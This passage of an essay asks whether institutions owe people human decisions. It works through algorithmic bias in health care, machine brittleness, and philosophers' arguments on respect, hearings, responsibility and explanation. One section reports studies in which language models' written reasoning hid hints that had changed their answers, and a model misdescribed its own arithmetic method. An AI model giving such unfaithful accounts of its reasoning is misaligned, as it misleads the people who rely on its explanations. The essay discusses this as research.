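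Researchers test language models for a similar weakness by altering familiar questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. One problem asked how many kiwis someone had picked and mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". All six models did worse, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. A doctor who knows why an answer is right should be able to notice when it is missing, though the study did not test whether doctors do.

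Developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures for these drops are out of date. A case that is rare in practice may also be well covered in a model's training data. Microsoft's diagnostic system did far better than generalist doctors on puzzling cases from a medical journal, perhaps because a disease that a family doctor sees once in a career appears many times in the medical literature. The risk is greatest where the written record is thin or misleading, and users often cannot tell when it is.

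### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can also go wrong on ordinary cases if its developers train it to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a well-known example, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider the rest of the top 45%.

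The hospital wanted to find the patients who most needed help. Need is hard to measure, but insurers record every bill, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more to treat. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with a middling score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

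But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the algorithm correctly predicted these lower costs, it gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to qualify. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

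Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients rose to 46.5%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this, because the unfairness came from real differences in spending.

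The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the racial bias in the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

### Apples and oranges

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticise the "Awful Human Argument", the argument that machines should decide because humans decide so badly. They accept that humans often do, but argue that machines differ from human decision-makers in kind and are not just better versions of them. They confine this objection to decisions about people, so it does not apply to Flint's pipes.

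Solove and Matsumi argue, in part, that machines give more weight to whatever is easy to count. In sentencing, an algorithm can estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, but it cannot settle how much that should matter compared with considerations such as what the offender deserves. A judge who has a precise-looking number for the first question may give less attention to the second. They also doubt that "accuracy" means much in sentencing, because there is a correct answer to whether someone committed a crime, but not necessarily to how long the sentence should be.

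Solove and Matsumi also argue that inconsistency can soften unfairness. If only some managers are biased against a certain kind of applicant, those applicants can find work with other managers, while an algorithm with the same bias applies it to every such applicant. Inconsistency still adds to the total error, so their argument favours it only where spreading errors across more people matters enough to justify more errors.

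For the same reasons, they doubt that combining humans and machines preserves the full strengths of both. Human flexibility means making exceptions, and every exception reduces the consistency that the machine offers. Obermeyer's doctors, for example, had both the score and the patient's records but mostly followed the score.

However, we can compare the results of two decision-makers even if they work in completely different ways. A judge and a model may reach a bail decision differently, but we can still check whether defendants turn up in court. Solove and Matsumi's argument is strongest for sentencing or university admissions, where people disagree about what a good result would be. Their claim about counting also fits older scoring tools better than language models, which can read a personal statement or a doctor's notes. That ability does not settle the harder question of whether a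 language model can weigh what it reads as a good judge would.

### Whether machine faults are easier to fix

Defenders of algorithms also reply that people can find and correct a machine's faults more easily than a human's. The health-care algorithm supports this. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Together they changed the algorithm's target from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and in tests the change cut this gap by 84%. It would be much harder to find out why thousands of doctors undertreat some of their patients, and harder still to change all those doctors at once.

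Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the results than when many firms use different methods. A single correction to the shared algorithm would then reach every firm that uses it.

But the correction depended on unusual access. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, along with patients' medical records. Most companies keep such details secret, and the manufacturer's willingness to cooperate may not be typical. Hospitals had already used the algorithm on millions of patients. The industry usually tested accuracy by comparing scores with cost, and the faults were easy to measure only after someone thought to compare the scores with illness. Broken-leg cases are harder still, because there may be too few of any one kind to measure.

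Even a careful audit can miss correlated errors if each organisation examines only its own decisions. New York City requires employers to have their hiring algorithms audited, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied what happens when several firms use the same algorithm. In the lender example, each lender's audit would show wrong refusals falling from 10% to 5%. Somebody would have to combine the records of all five lenders to discover that 5,000 people can no longer borrow from anyone.

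## Whether people are owed a human decision

Better design might remove many of the faults that make machines risky, such as shared errors and badly chosen targets. Suppose a machine then judged people in every group more accurately than any available human. Anyone who still wanted a human to decide would have to explain what institutions owe people besides accuracy.

A claimant may prefer a human decision without being owed one. An agency can weigh her preference against the cost, as it would a preference for evening appointments. If it owes her a human decision, it wrongs her by withholding one, even when the machine's answer is right. But if the machine wrongly refuses 5 in every 100 eligible claimants and a human wrongly refuses 10, a right to a human decision leaves 5 more people in every 100 without money they should have had, and anyone who defends the right has to justify that loss.

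### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something can be missing from a grave decision even when it is correct. She starts from recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for treating someone as a person whose standing limits what others may do to them. This differs from admiration. A judge may see nothing to admire in a murderer and still owe him recognition respect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

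1. Anyone who makes a grave decision about a person owes that person recognition respect.
2. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it as their own judgment while aware of what it will do to that person's life.
3. An AI system cannot bear this weight, and a human who merely reports its output does not bear it either.
4. So institutions owe the person a decision that a human endorses, even if the AI system would have reached the same one.

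Susienka has in mind judges, doctors and others whose roles give them duties to particular people. She grants that AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she says they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability, so they cannot appreciate what a life sentence means to the person receiving it.

Huq had already questioned whether a human decision-maker respects people more than a machine does. In welfare offices and criminal courts, an official may judge someone in a few minutes, dislike them for a bad reason and discuss their failings in public. A machine would spare them this. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that people found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that a machine might also make claiming welfare less humiliating.

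These examples show that a human decision can fail to respect someone, but they don't show that a machine's decision can respect anyone. Susienka could agree that a judge who barely looks up from the file has not borne the moral weight of the decision, and say that the state owes the defendant a better judge. But if a court gives each case five minutes, a right to a human decision gets the defendant only five minutes with a judge. Susienka describes a right to an attentive human, and courts would need many more judges to provide it.

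Her argument also allows a judge to benefit from the machine's accuracy. The judge could read its recommendation, think about the defendant and adopt the recommendation as her own judgment. Susienka doubts that this would protect people in practice, because reviewers face pressure to go along with the system. But if the judge did think carefully about the case, it is hard to see what the defendant would lack.

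Susienka accepts that someone from a group the courts have treated badly might prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to forbid this. People could then give up their right to a human decision. That works well when the person choosing bears all the risk, as a patient largely does, but less well for bail, where a mistake may also harm a future victim.

### What judging does for those who judge

Susienka also thinks that handing over grave decisions harms the people who hand them over. Making such decisions exercises their moral abilities and reminds them that they are responsible for their society. If they stop, those abilities weaken, and they become less able to live up to their dignity. She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracy breaks down when people feel their participation makes no difference. A judge who has to face the people she sentences may also start to ask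 whether the law is too harsh.

Huq accepts that human discretion can help the law change over time, but replies that this benefits the legal system and so does not give any individual a right to a human decision. Other institutions could also revise the law, and the benefit would not require a human in every case. If judges decided one case in ten and a machine decided the rest, the judges would still see how the law affects people. Defendants whose cases the machine decided could not complain that the state had denied them something it owed them.

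### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets. Applied to institutions, the argument is:

1. When a grave decision wrongly harms someone, there should be somebody who is responsible for it.
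2. People are fairly responsible only for what they could foresee or control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine will do in each case, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So institutions should not leave grave decisions to such machines.

The usual reply is that designers, buyers and officials can answer for the system even if they could not foresee the particular mistake. Suppose an official buys software that wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants for fraud, and runs it on 50,000 honest claimants. She can expect about 1,000 false accusations, although she cannot say who will face them, so she can answer for accepting that error rate and for whether the accused can clear their names. Designers can answer for choices such as predicting the cost of patients' care instead of their need. The law already makes employers pay for harm that careless employees do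 at work, even when the employer could not have predicted it.

Someone can be required to pay for harm without deserving blame for it. When a machine causes harm, sometimes everyone involved will have acted reasonably and nobody will deserve blame, but the same is true when a careful doctor misses a tumour. The responsibility gap is therefore a better reason to settle in advance who must answer for the harm a machine causes than to insist on a human decision.

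The institution also has to choose the right person to hold responsible. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Making the most junior reviewer answer for everything would formally assign responsibility, but it would let the people who chose the system avoid it.

Susienka distinguishes her argument from the one about responsibility gaps. Such gaps matter when a decision goes wrong, but she thinks a defendant can be denied recognition respect even when his sentence is right. Naming someone to answer for mistakes would therefore not meet her objection.

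### Whom people blame

Designers and users could escape responsibility for an AI system's harmful decisions if people blamed only the machine. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, on how people assign blame for such decisions. Participants put a lot of blame on both developers and users. Perceived unfairness mainly affected how much they blamed developers, while perceived harm had more effect on how much they blamed users.

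How much people blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all, and little on unfairness or harm. People who thought it made sense blamed the machine as much as they blamed the humans. This finding rests partly on participants' written reasons, because an attempt in the third study to change how autonomous the system seemed to them failed.

The first study also found that a simple explanation from the system did not shift the blame. When the explanation showed that the system had discriminated by race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more but did not blame the machine more.

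Lima and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for bail decisions. Most studies they reviewed found that people blame AI systems less than humans but more than simpler machines, such as vending machines.

The results are mildly reassuring, since people who blamed the machine still seemed to blame the humans. But the experiments measured whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves it. Nobody loses a job over blame in an experiment, so the results also don't show that the public would succeed in holding a real agency to account.

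### Being heard

People who face a grave decision usually want to give their side. This leads to another argument for a human:

1. Institutions owe people a hearing before making a grave decision about them.
2. A hearing requires a decision-maker who can take in reasons nobody anticipated and change the decision because of them.
3. A machine can consider only the kinds of facts its designers chose.
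4. So institutions owe people a human decision-maker.

Many people share the worry behind the third premise. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops where 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States discussed imaginary cases, including a stroke diagnosis and a job application. Participants thought AI could do mechanical tasks well but was too rigid for morally complex judgments. They feared losing what the researchers call "negotiability", the chance to go beyond formal criteria and work around the system.

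The workshops took place in 2019, before ChatGPT. A language model can now read a claimant's letter and respond to a reason its designers never listed, so the third premise is no longer true of every machine.

Huq also questions whether taking part in a decision matters for its own sake, even if it changes nothing. The idea has some support in American law, where criminal defendants have a right to represent themselves even if they would do better with a lawyer. Huq thinks the underlying right is to choose who speaks for you, since most defendants leave the speaking to a lawyer. But that right does not settle who should listen, and the lawyer still addresses a human judge. Huq admits that he may not have a complete reply to the view that a state earns its citizens' allegiance partly by letting them participate.

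A hearing can also correct mistakes. Catherine Taylor's case, in which a background check wrongly flagged her, shows how valuable one careful person can be. Huq replies that people whom the machine rightly refused will appeal too, and that a human reviewer may not be able to tell them from people it wrongly refused.

Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 claimants, 100 of them wrongly. All 100 appeal, along with 300 of those it rightly refused. A reviewer who judges 80% of each group correctly will leave 20 wrongful refusals in place and wrongly approve 60 claims, so errors fall from 100 to 80. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, there will be 30 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful approvals, and errors rise to 120. Review reduces errors here only if the reviewer is right more than 75% of the time, because the machine was already right in 300 of the 400 appealed cases.

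The result changes if some errors matter more than others. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone, the reviewer only needs to be right more than half the time. Huq's reply is therefore strongest when wrongful approvals do serious harm, as when a court releases someone who then commits a violent crime. It is weaker for a small welfare payment. But the example assumes that everyone with a good case appeals, and Huq expects appeals to depend partly on wealth and social class.

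Huq also cites the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. They bound judges until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. One study found that differences between judges then doubled, and some research found that racial disparities grew. Greater differences do not prove that sentences got worse, since judges could have been responding to facts that the guidelines ignored, though Huq doubts that they were.

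A hearing is less useful when the law already specifies which facts count. A driver who exceeds a limit of 50 miles per hour has broken it whatever her reasons, but if the law told people to "drive reasonably", she could argue that her speed was reasonable. The chance to be heard is therefore a stronger reason for a human decision when the decision requires judgment than when it applies a precise rule.

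### One human judging another

The philosopher John Tasioulas has a reason for wanting a human listener that does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. In an interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says that even if AI systems reached better outcomes, their decisions might lack the "reciprocity and solidarity" that is possible when one human judges another. One way to spell this out is:

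1. A human judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and could one day stand trial herself.
2. This makes the relationship between them valuable apart from the verdict.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison, so it cannot have this relationship with the defendant.
4. So something valuable disappears when a machine judges, even if it judges correctly.

The argument fits Tasioulas's wider view. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he objects to an approach to AI that aims only to satisfy as many human preferences as possible. He thinks that how people reach decisions, and whether they take part in them, can matter as well as the outcome.

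*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) opens with a passage from Plato about two ways of practising medicine. One doctor persuades his patient to cooperate before treating him, while the other just treats him. Plato's speakers prefer the first, partly because the second makes the patient more hostile. That reason concerns results, and a machine that was good at persuasion might achieve the same ones. The passage therefore supports persuading people more clearly than it supports having a human do the persuading.

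Huq replies that the need for a human may be a product of present habits. What seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation, and he suggests that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". But people can get used to losing something valuable, so a change in their feelings would not show that nothing had been lost.

A bigger problem for Tasioulas is that the state may not owe the defendant this relationship even if it is valuable, especially if providing it would mean more wrong verdicts. A jury may fit his argument better than a judge, because jurors are ordinary citizens who return to the same life as the defendant's neighbours. Huq thinks the constitutional right to a jury would probably stop an American court from letting a machine decide guilt, but he doesn't treat this as settling the moral question.

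A right to a human decision need not apply everywhere. A 2024 white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI proposes a qualified version that would bar AI from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them.

### Being treated as an individual

Another common complaint is that machines judge people by what others like them have done. The argument is:

1. Institutions owe people a judgment based on their own conduct and circumstances.
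2. A machine judges people by their statistical resemblance to others.
3. So institutions owe people a human judgment.

Susienka objects to being judged by her zip code or her parents' actions, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The claim about probability is too strong, since the odds matter even in a single case, as the Russian roulette example shows.

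Huq replies that machines can use facts about the individual and that humans also generalise. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, and few people think this fails to treat people as individuals. He sees no obvious reason to treat a prediction about bail differently.

He takes the complaint more seriously when the state assigns responsibility for something in the past. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner is out of the room and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes the same thing because she can see it. Both may be right, but if the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have noticed.

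Suppose that 90% of the workers on a night shift stole stock. A system given only the list of who worked that shift could correctly give each worker a 90% chance of being a thief. An honest worker would get the same score, so being honest could not have protected her. Camera footage, by contrast, would have shown her leaving the stock alone.

Huq concludes that punishing people on purely statistical evidence weakens deterrence, but he regards deterrence as the state's interest and not the individual's. This seems hasty, because people have a strong interest in being able to avoid punishment by behaving well, and the honest worker has lost that ability.

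Even so, her complaint is about evidence and is no reason to prefer a human decision-maker. A manager who dismissed the whole shift on the 90% figure would wrong her, while a machine that checked the footage might not. People may well be owed individual evidence, but the second premise is false of machines that use such evidence.

### Mercy

Some argue that the state should keep human decision-makers because a person whom the law rightly condemns may still hope for mercy, and only someone who can feel compassion and is free to depart from the rule can grant it. Huq replies that, by definition, nobody has a right to mercy, so it cannot support a right to a human decision. He adds that mercy is increasingly rare in criminal justice.

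His reply leaves out a possible right to ask for mercy. A prisoner with no right to parole may still have a right to be considered for it by a parole board. Similarly, the state might owe a condemned person a chance to seek mercy from someone who can grant it. The state could provide that chance even if a machine set the sentence, by having a human official hear pleas to reduce it.

Mercy also makes decisions less consistent, because it depends on which official hears the plea and whom that official finds sympathetic. Two people who committed the same crime and feel the same remorse may receive different sentences. Someone who values mercy has to accept some inconsistency, although an official could reduce it by keeping a record of past decisions.

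### What could replace the right

Huq tentatively concludes that people would do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the common standards of its industry. He says more work is needed on what due process, privacy and equality require. The remedy for a bad system would be to test and repair it for everyone, instead of having a human reconsider one case at a time.

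"Well-calibrated" has to mean more here than it usually does in statistics. There, it means that about 70% of the people a system gives a 70% risk have the predicted outcome. The American health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs would have passed a test that checked only whether its cost predictions were calibrated.

The right Huq proposes also offers little to someone in Taylor's position. He says that whether anyone wronged her depends on whether the system was flawed, not just on whether it made a mistake in her case. But checking whether a record belongs to the right Catherine Taylor is much easier than judging whether a defendant is dangerous. A sensible version of his right would include a quick way to correct false records, whether or not a human makes the correction.

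In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese goes further than Huq. He thinks people may eventually demand a moral or legal right to a machine decision when the machine does better. He cites eBay's automated system for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

The eBay example shows only what customers like in refund disputes, which is weak evidence of what a court owes a defendant. Accuracy would be a better basis for the right Coglianese describes. If the state knew that its judges jailed twice as many harmless people as an available machine would, someone jailed by a judge could reasonably ask why the state had used the worse method.

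Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed in all its aims, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. He gave some reasons in an earlier outline, *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025). One rule has to cover fields as different as consumer credit and health care, adding a human can make decisions worse, and regulators and courts have disagreed about basic questions such as when a decision is "solely" automated.

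Adams-Prassl would involve humans at other points. The people a system will affect could help shape it before anyone uses it. Afterwards, they could challenge individual decisions, and someone could regularly review the system's overall effects. He would still consider banning the automation of specific decisions, such as dismissing a worker. The EU's Platform Work Directive already requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account.

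His argument counts more against a general legal right than against the moral claim behind it, because people can be owed something that a badly drafted law fails to deliver. Britain will be a test case for going without a general right. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* quotes Adams-Prassl as saying that the country would no longer have one as of January 2026. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the new British law reserves its strongest protections for decisions that use especially sensitive kinds of data.

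### Pipes, a scan and a life sentence

The arguments apply very differently to choosing which pipes to dig up, reading a medical scan and passing a life sentence.

| Argument | Pipes | Scan | Life sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral weight | No | For treatment, not for reading the image | Yes |
| Responsibility | The city can answer for the method | The hospital can answer for the method | The state can answer for the method |
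| Being heard | On whose street comes first | On symptoms and treatment | Yes |
| Reciprocity | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Individual treatment | No | Calls for evidence about this patient | Calls for evidence about this defendant |
| Mercy | No | No | Yes, at sentencing or later |

In Flint, residents had a fair claim to be heard about priorities. The city could have asked them whether homes with small children should come first, and then used the model to find lead pipes in those homes, since no person needs to take moral responsibility for predicting what a pipe is made of.

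Reading a scan should be distinguished from deciding on treatment. Suppose a machine misses 5 of every 100 tumours and a radiologist misses 10. Insisting on the radiologist would leave five more patients with an undetected tumour, and it is hard to see how that respects them. The duties to patients that Susienka emphasises give a doctor a reason to use the better reader. The doctor's own judgment matters more afterwards, when she tells the patient what the scan showed, asks what risks he would accept and recommends a treatment.

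The case for a human decision is strongest for a life sentence. This is also where it is hardest to understand what it means to assume the machine is more accurate, because, as Solove and Matsumi argue, a sentence may have no correct length. The argument that a human decision leads to extra errors is weaker if nobody can say what an error would be.

Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. Susienka cites him as an advocate of a right to a human decision, although his article rejects that right. They would probably agree about this case, but for different reasons. Huq relies on what machines can do, so better machines might change his answer. Susienka thinks the defendant is owed a human decision even if the machine would choose the right sentence. For her, the judge would have to hear the defendant, consider what prison will do to his life and endorse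 the sentence as their own. Signing the recommended sentence after a glance at the file would not be enough.

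## Explanations, and uncertainty about what counts as better

Another argument for requiring human decision-makers is that institutions owe people reasons for grave decisions, and only a human can give those reasons. For example, a judge who has thought about a life sentence and endorsed it can also tell the defendant why she chose it.

The claim that only humans can give reasons was easier to defend when most software produced only a score. Language models now write reasons too. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have a language model draft rulings on unemployment benefits for a human referee to check and sign. The plan is meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Anyone who objects to such rulings has to explain what is wrong with the machine's reasons. One possible answer is that the stated reasons may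 not be what produced the decision.

### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. These models are made of simple units with so many links between them that even the developers usually can't say what each link contributes.

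Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that this is a double standard, because humans can't explain their decisions so fully either. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explaining an action by a person's beliefs and desires from explaining it by what happened in their brain. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and wants to save for a house. We could in principle also describe what happened in her brain, but that would not help a friend who wanted to know her reasons. Judges and officials also explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues think machine decisions should be explained in the same way. They support a legal right to an explanation, but not a demand for the machine's inner workings that would force institutions to use a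 less accurate system.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, gives a practical reason for keeping the human standard. An agency that has to justify every decision in ordinary language, no matter how it reached the decision, remains responsible for it, and people can question the agency about its reasons.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that some situations call for a higher standard for machines. When a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, people need to know how it works to understand the fault. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. We would accept an explanation like "It was trying to prevent a stall" from Mary, but engineers needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that humans have a right to privacy that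 machines lack, which might justify examining a machine more closely than a person.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the phrase "double standard" suggests, because a claimant and an engineer need different explanations. The claimant wants to know which facts counted against her, and the engineer wants to find the fault before it affects every other claimant. An institution can owe the engineer more detail about a machine than anyone could get about a clerk, and still use some machines that nobody fully understands. Researchers whose work The Psychologist describes warn that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter standards could harm social welfare, since we "delude ourselves" that we understand human decision-makers. The magazine rightly adds that someone must first show that the algorithm is more accurate.

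### How well people and models report their reasons

Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as the knit or weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered.

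In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

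These were quick choices about unimportant things, whereas a judge may spend weeks on an opinion. People can also detect more of the swaps with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, an interviewer first guided some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen, and those participants detected 80% of the swaps. The experiments show that a sincere explanation can be false, but they don't show how often judges' explanations are false.

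Language models have a similar weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Another Anthropic team traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

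Later results were more encouraging. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models hints that they could use only by working through several steps, and the models nearly always wrote out those steps. A model's written reasoning therefore seems more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of flats or loans in particular ways, without telling them the weights. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, and further training improved their reports.

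Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the percentages are dated. But even if a model's explanation is no more honest than a human's, it is easier to test. Researchers can change one detail in a prompt, rerun the model hundreds of times and see whether its stated reason matches the effect. They can't do this with a judge, who would remember the case.

### The judge who flips a coin

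In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Courtney Cox (2026) argues that even a judge who knows her own reasons perfectly will often not state them. Cox thinks critics of machines want an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the ones that produced it. Alignment matters because a judge could rule against one ethnic group every time and still write a sound legal argument for each ruling. The losing side would be treated unfairly, and nobody could use the published reasons to predict the next ruling.

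Cox's argument depends on normative uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the facts. A driverless car might calculate exactly whom it will injure if it swerves, but its designers could still be unsure whether it ought to swerve. Judges face the same problem when they know the facts but are unsure how a judge ought to decide.

Cox imagines a lawsuit called *Primo v. Turner*. Turner sees an empty driverless car speeding towards a crowded intersection. She hacks it and makes it turn right, knowing that it will hit Primo, a cyclist. Primo sues, and Turner replies that she acted out of public necessity, a legal defence for people who cause harm to prevent a public disaster. The judge thinks two theories of what he ought to do are equally likely to be correct. Under one, Turner is liable because she used Primo's body merely as a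 means of saving others, while under the other, public necessity is a complete defence. The right ruling is obvious under each theory, and the opposite ruling would be a serious mistake.

The judge has no reason to prefer either side, so he can rationally flip a coin. It comes up for Turner. He now has to decide whether to mention the coin in his opinion.

| Ruling | If the first theory is right | If the second theory is right |
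|---|---|---|
| Primo wins | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the judge says he flipped a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

A ruling that mentions the coin is certainly wrong, because the case is not a toss-up under either theory. Without that mention, the ruling has an even chance of being right, so a rational judge leaves out the coin and writes that public necessity is a complete defence. His explanation is not aligned, even though he has no prejudice to hide and has tried to do the right thing.

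Few cases are this evenly balanced, but Cox says that the problem also arises when a judge finds one theory more likely or breaks the tie in a more respectable way. For example, the judge might rule against whichever party can better afford the loss. If he gave that reason in *Primo*, he would imply that people may use a cyclist's body as long as the cyclist has good health insurance.

A judge who thought he owed the parties complete candour might not agree that the honest opinion is obviously wrong. Cox replies that a judge can't reshape theories of judging at will, and that in some cases no plausible theory will favour the honest opinion. That seems right, but then her result depends on which theories the judge takes seriously. Cox acknowledges that some judges admit doubt in their opinions, but she thinks this has a downside, and that a judge who admits doubt when it defeats his own aim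 is being irrational.

In easy cases all the plausible theories lead to the same answer, so the judge has nothing to hide. But Cox points out that the judge's opinion then doesn't show which theory he follows, or what he will do when they lead to different answers. People have the same worry about a machine that has behaved well so far.

If Cox is right, critics can't prefer human judges on the ground that they give aligned explanations. But Pasquale wants a judge to be a responsible person who has thought about the case. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider people's objections before deciding on a development near a site that First Nations women held sacred. The minister had relied on a summary of some of the objections. The court held that he had to know what the objections said and form his own view of them. Pasquale would relax the requirement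 for simple, low-stakes cases, such as a fishing licence, if people can appeal to a human.

The judge in *Primo* could meet this standard, since he could read everything and think hard before reaching for the coin. Pasquale's argument therefore survives Cox's objection, but it now rests on the value of a person having considered the case, rather than on humans being more transparent. As in Susienka's argument, that value has to justify any extra errors. It is also hard to check afterwards whether the person really thought about the case.

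### Picking the likelier rule

Cox then turns to the better-decision argument. Institutions can offer people the better decision only if they know what "better" means. Defenders of machines, such as Huq, tend to treat this as a problem for designers to settle before switching the system on. In Cox's words, they "just pick" a rule.

Normative uncertainty differs from a technical fault, though the two are easy to confuse. The developers of the health-care algorithm knew which patients it was meant to find but chose the wrong target. Had they faced normative uncertainty, they would not have known which patients ought to come first. Normative uncertainty also differs from disagreement, because one person deciding alone can be unsure.

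Suppose a welfare agency has to decide what to do about people who apply late because they were ill. Under rule A it refuses them, and under rule B it accepts them. The agency's director gives A a 60% chance of being the right rule and B 40%. If the agency follows A and A is wrong, a sick person loses income she was owed, and the director puts this cost at 10. If the agency follows B and B is wrong, it pays a small sum it did not owe, at a cost of 1. The expected losses per case are:

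following A: 0.4 × 10 = 4

following B: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The director should choose B, even though she thinks A is more likely to be right. She should follow A only if she is more than 10/11 (about 91%) confident in it. The calculation works like the one for dismissing a worker, except that the uncertainty is about which rule is right rather than what the worker did.

A more accurate machine would not help with this choice. If the director had picked A just because it was the likelier rule, a machine could apply it perfectly to every file, and an auditor who checked the decisions against A would find no errors. The agency's expected loss would still be more than six times as large as necessary.

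In another of Cox's examples, the judge doesn't have to weigh downsides. Under the more likely theory, the judge may rule for either side, but under the less likely one, only a ruling for the plaintiff is right. So ruling for the plaintiff is safe whichever theory is true. A machine that follows only the more likely theory might still rule for the defendant and risk a mistake for no benefit.

Leaving the choice to humans doesn't solve the problem either. If 60% of officials followed A and 40% followed B, whichever rule is right, the average expected loss would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.64. This is lower than the expected loss of 4 from a machine that always follows A, but much higher than the 0.6 from one that always follows B. Cox objects to picking a rule without considering how bad a mistake would be, and humans do this too.

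### Comparing costs across moral views

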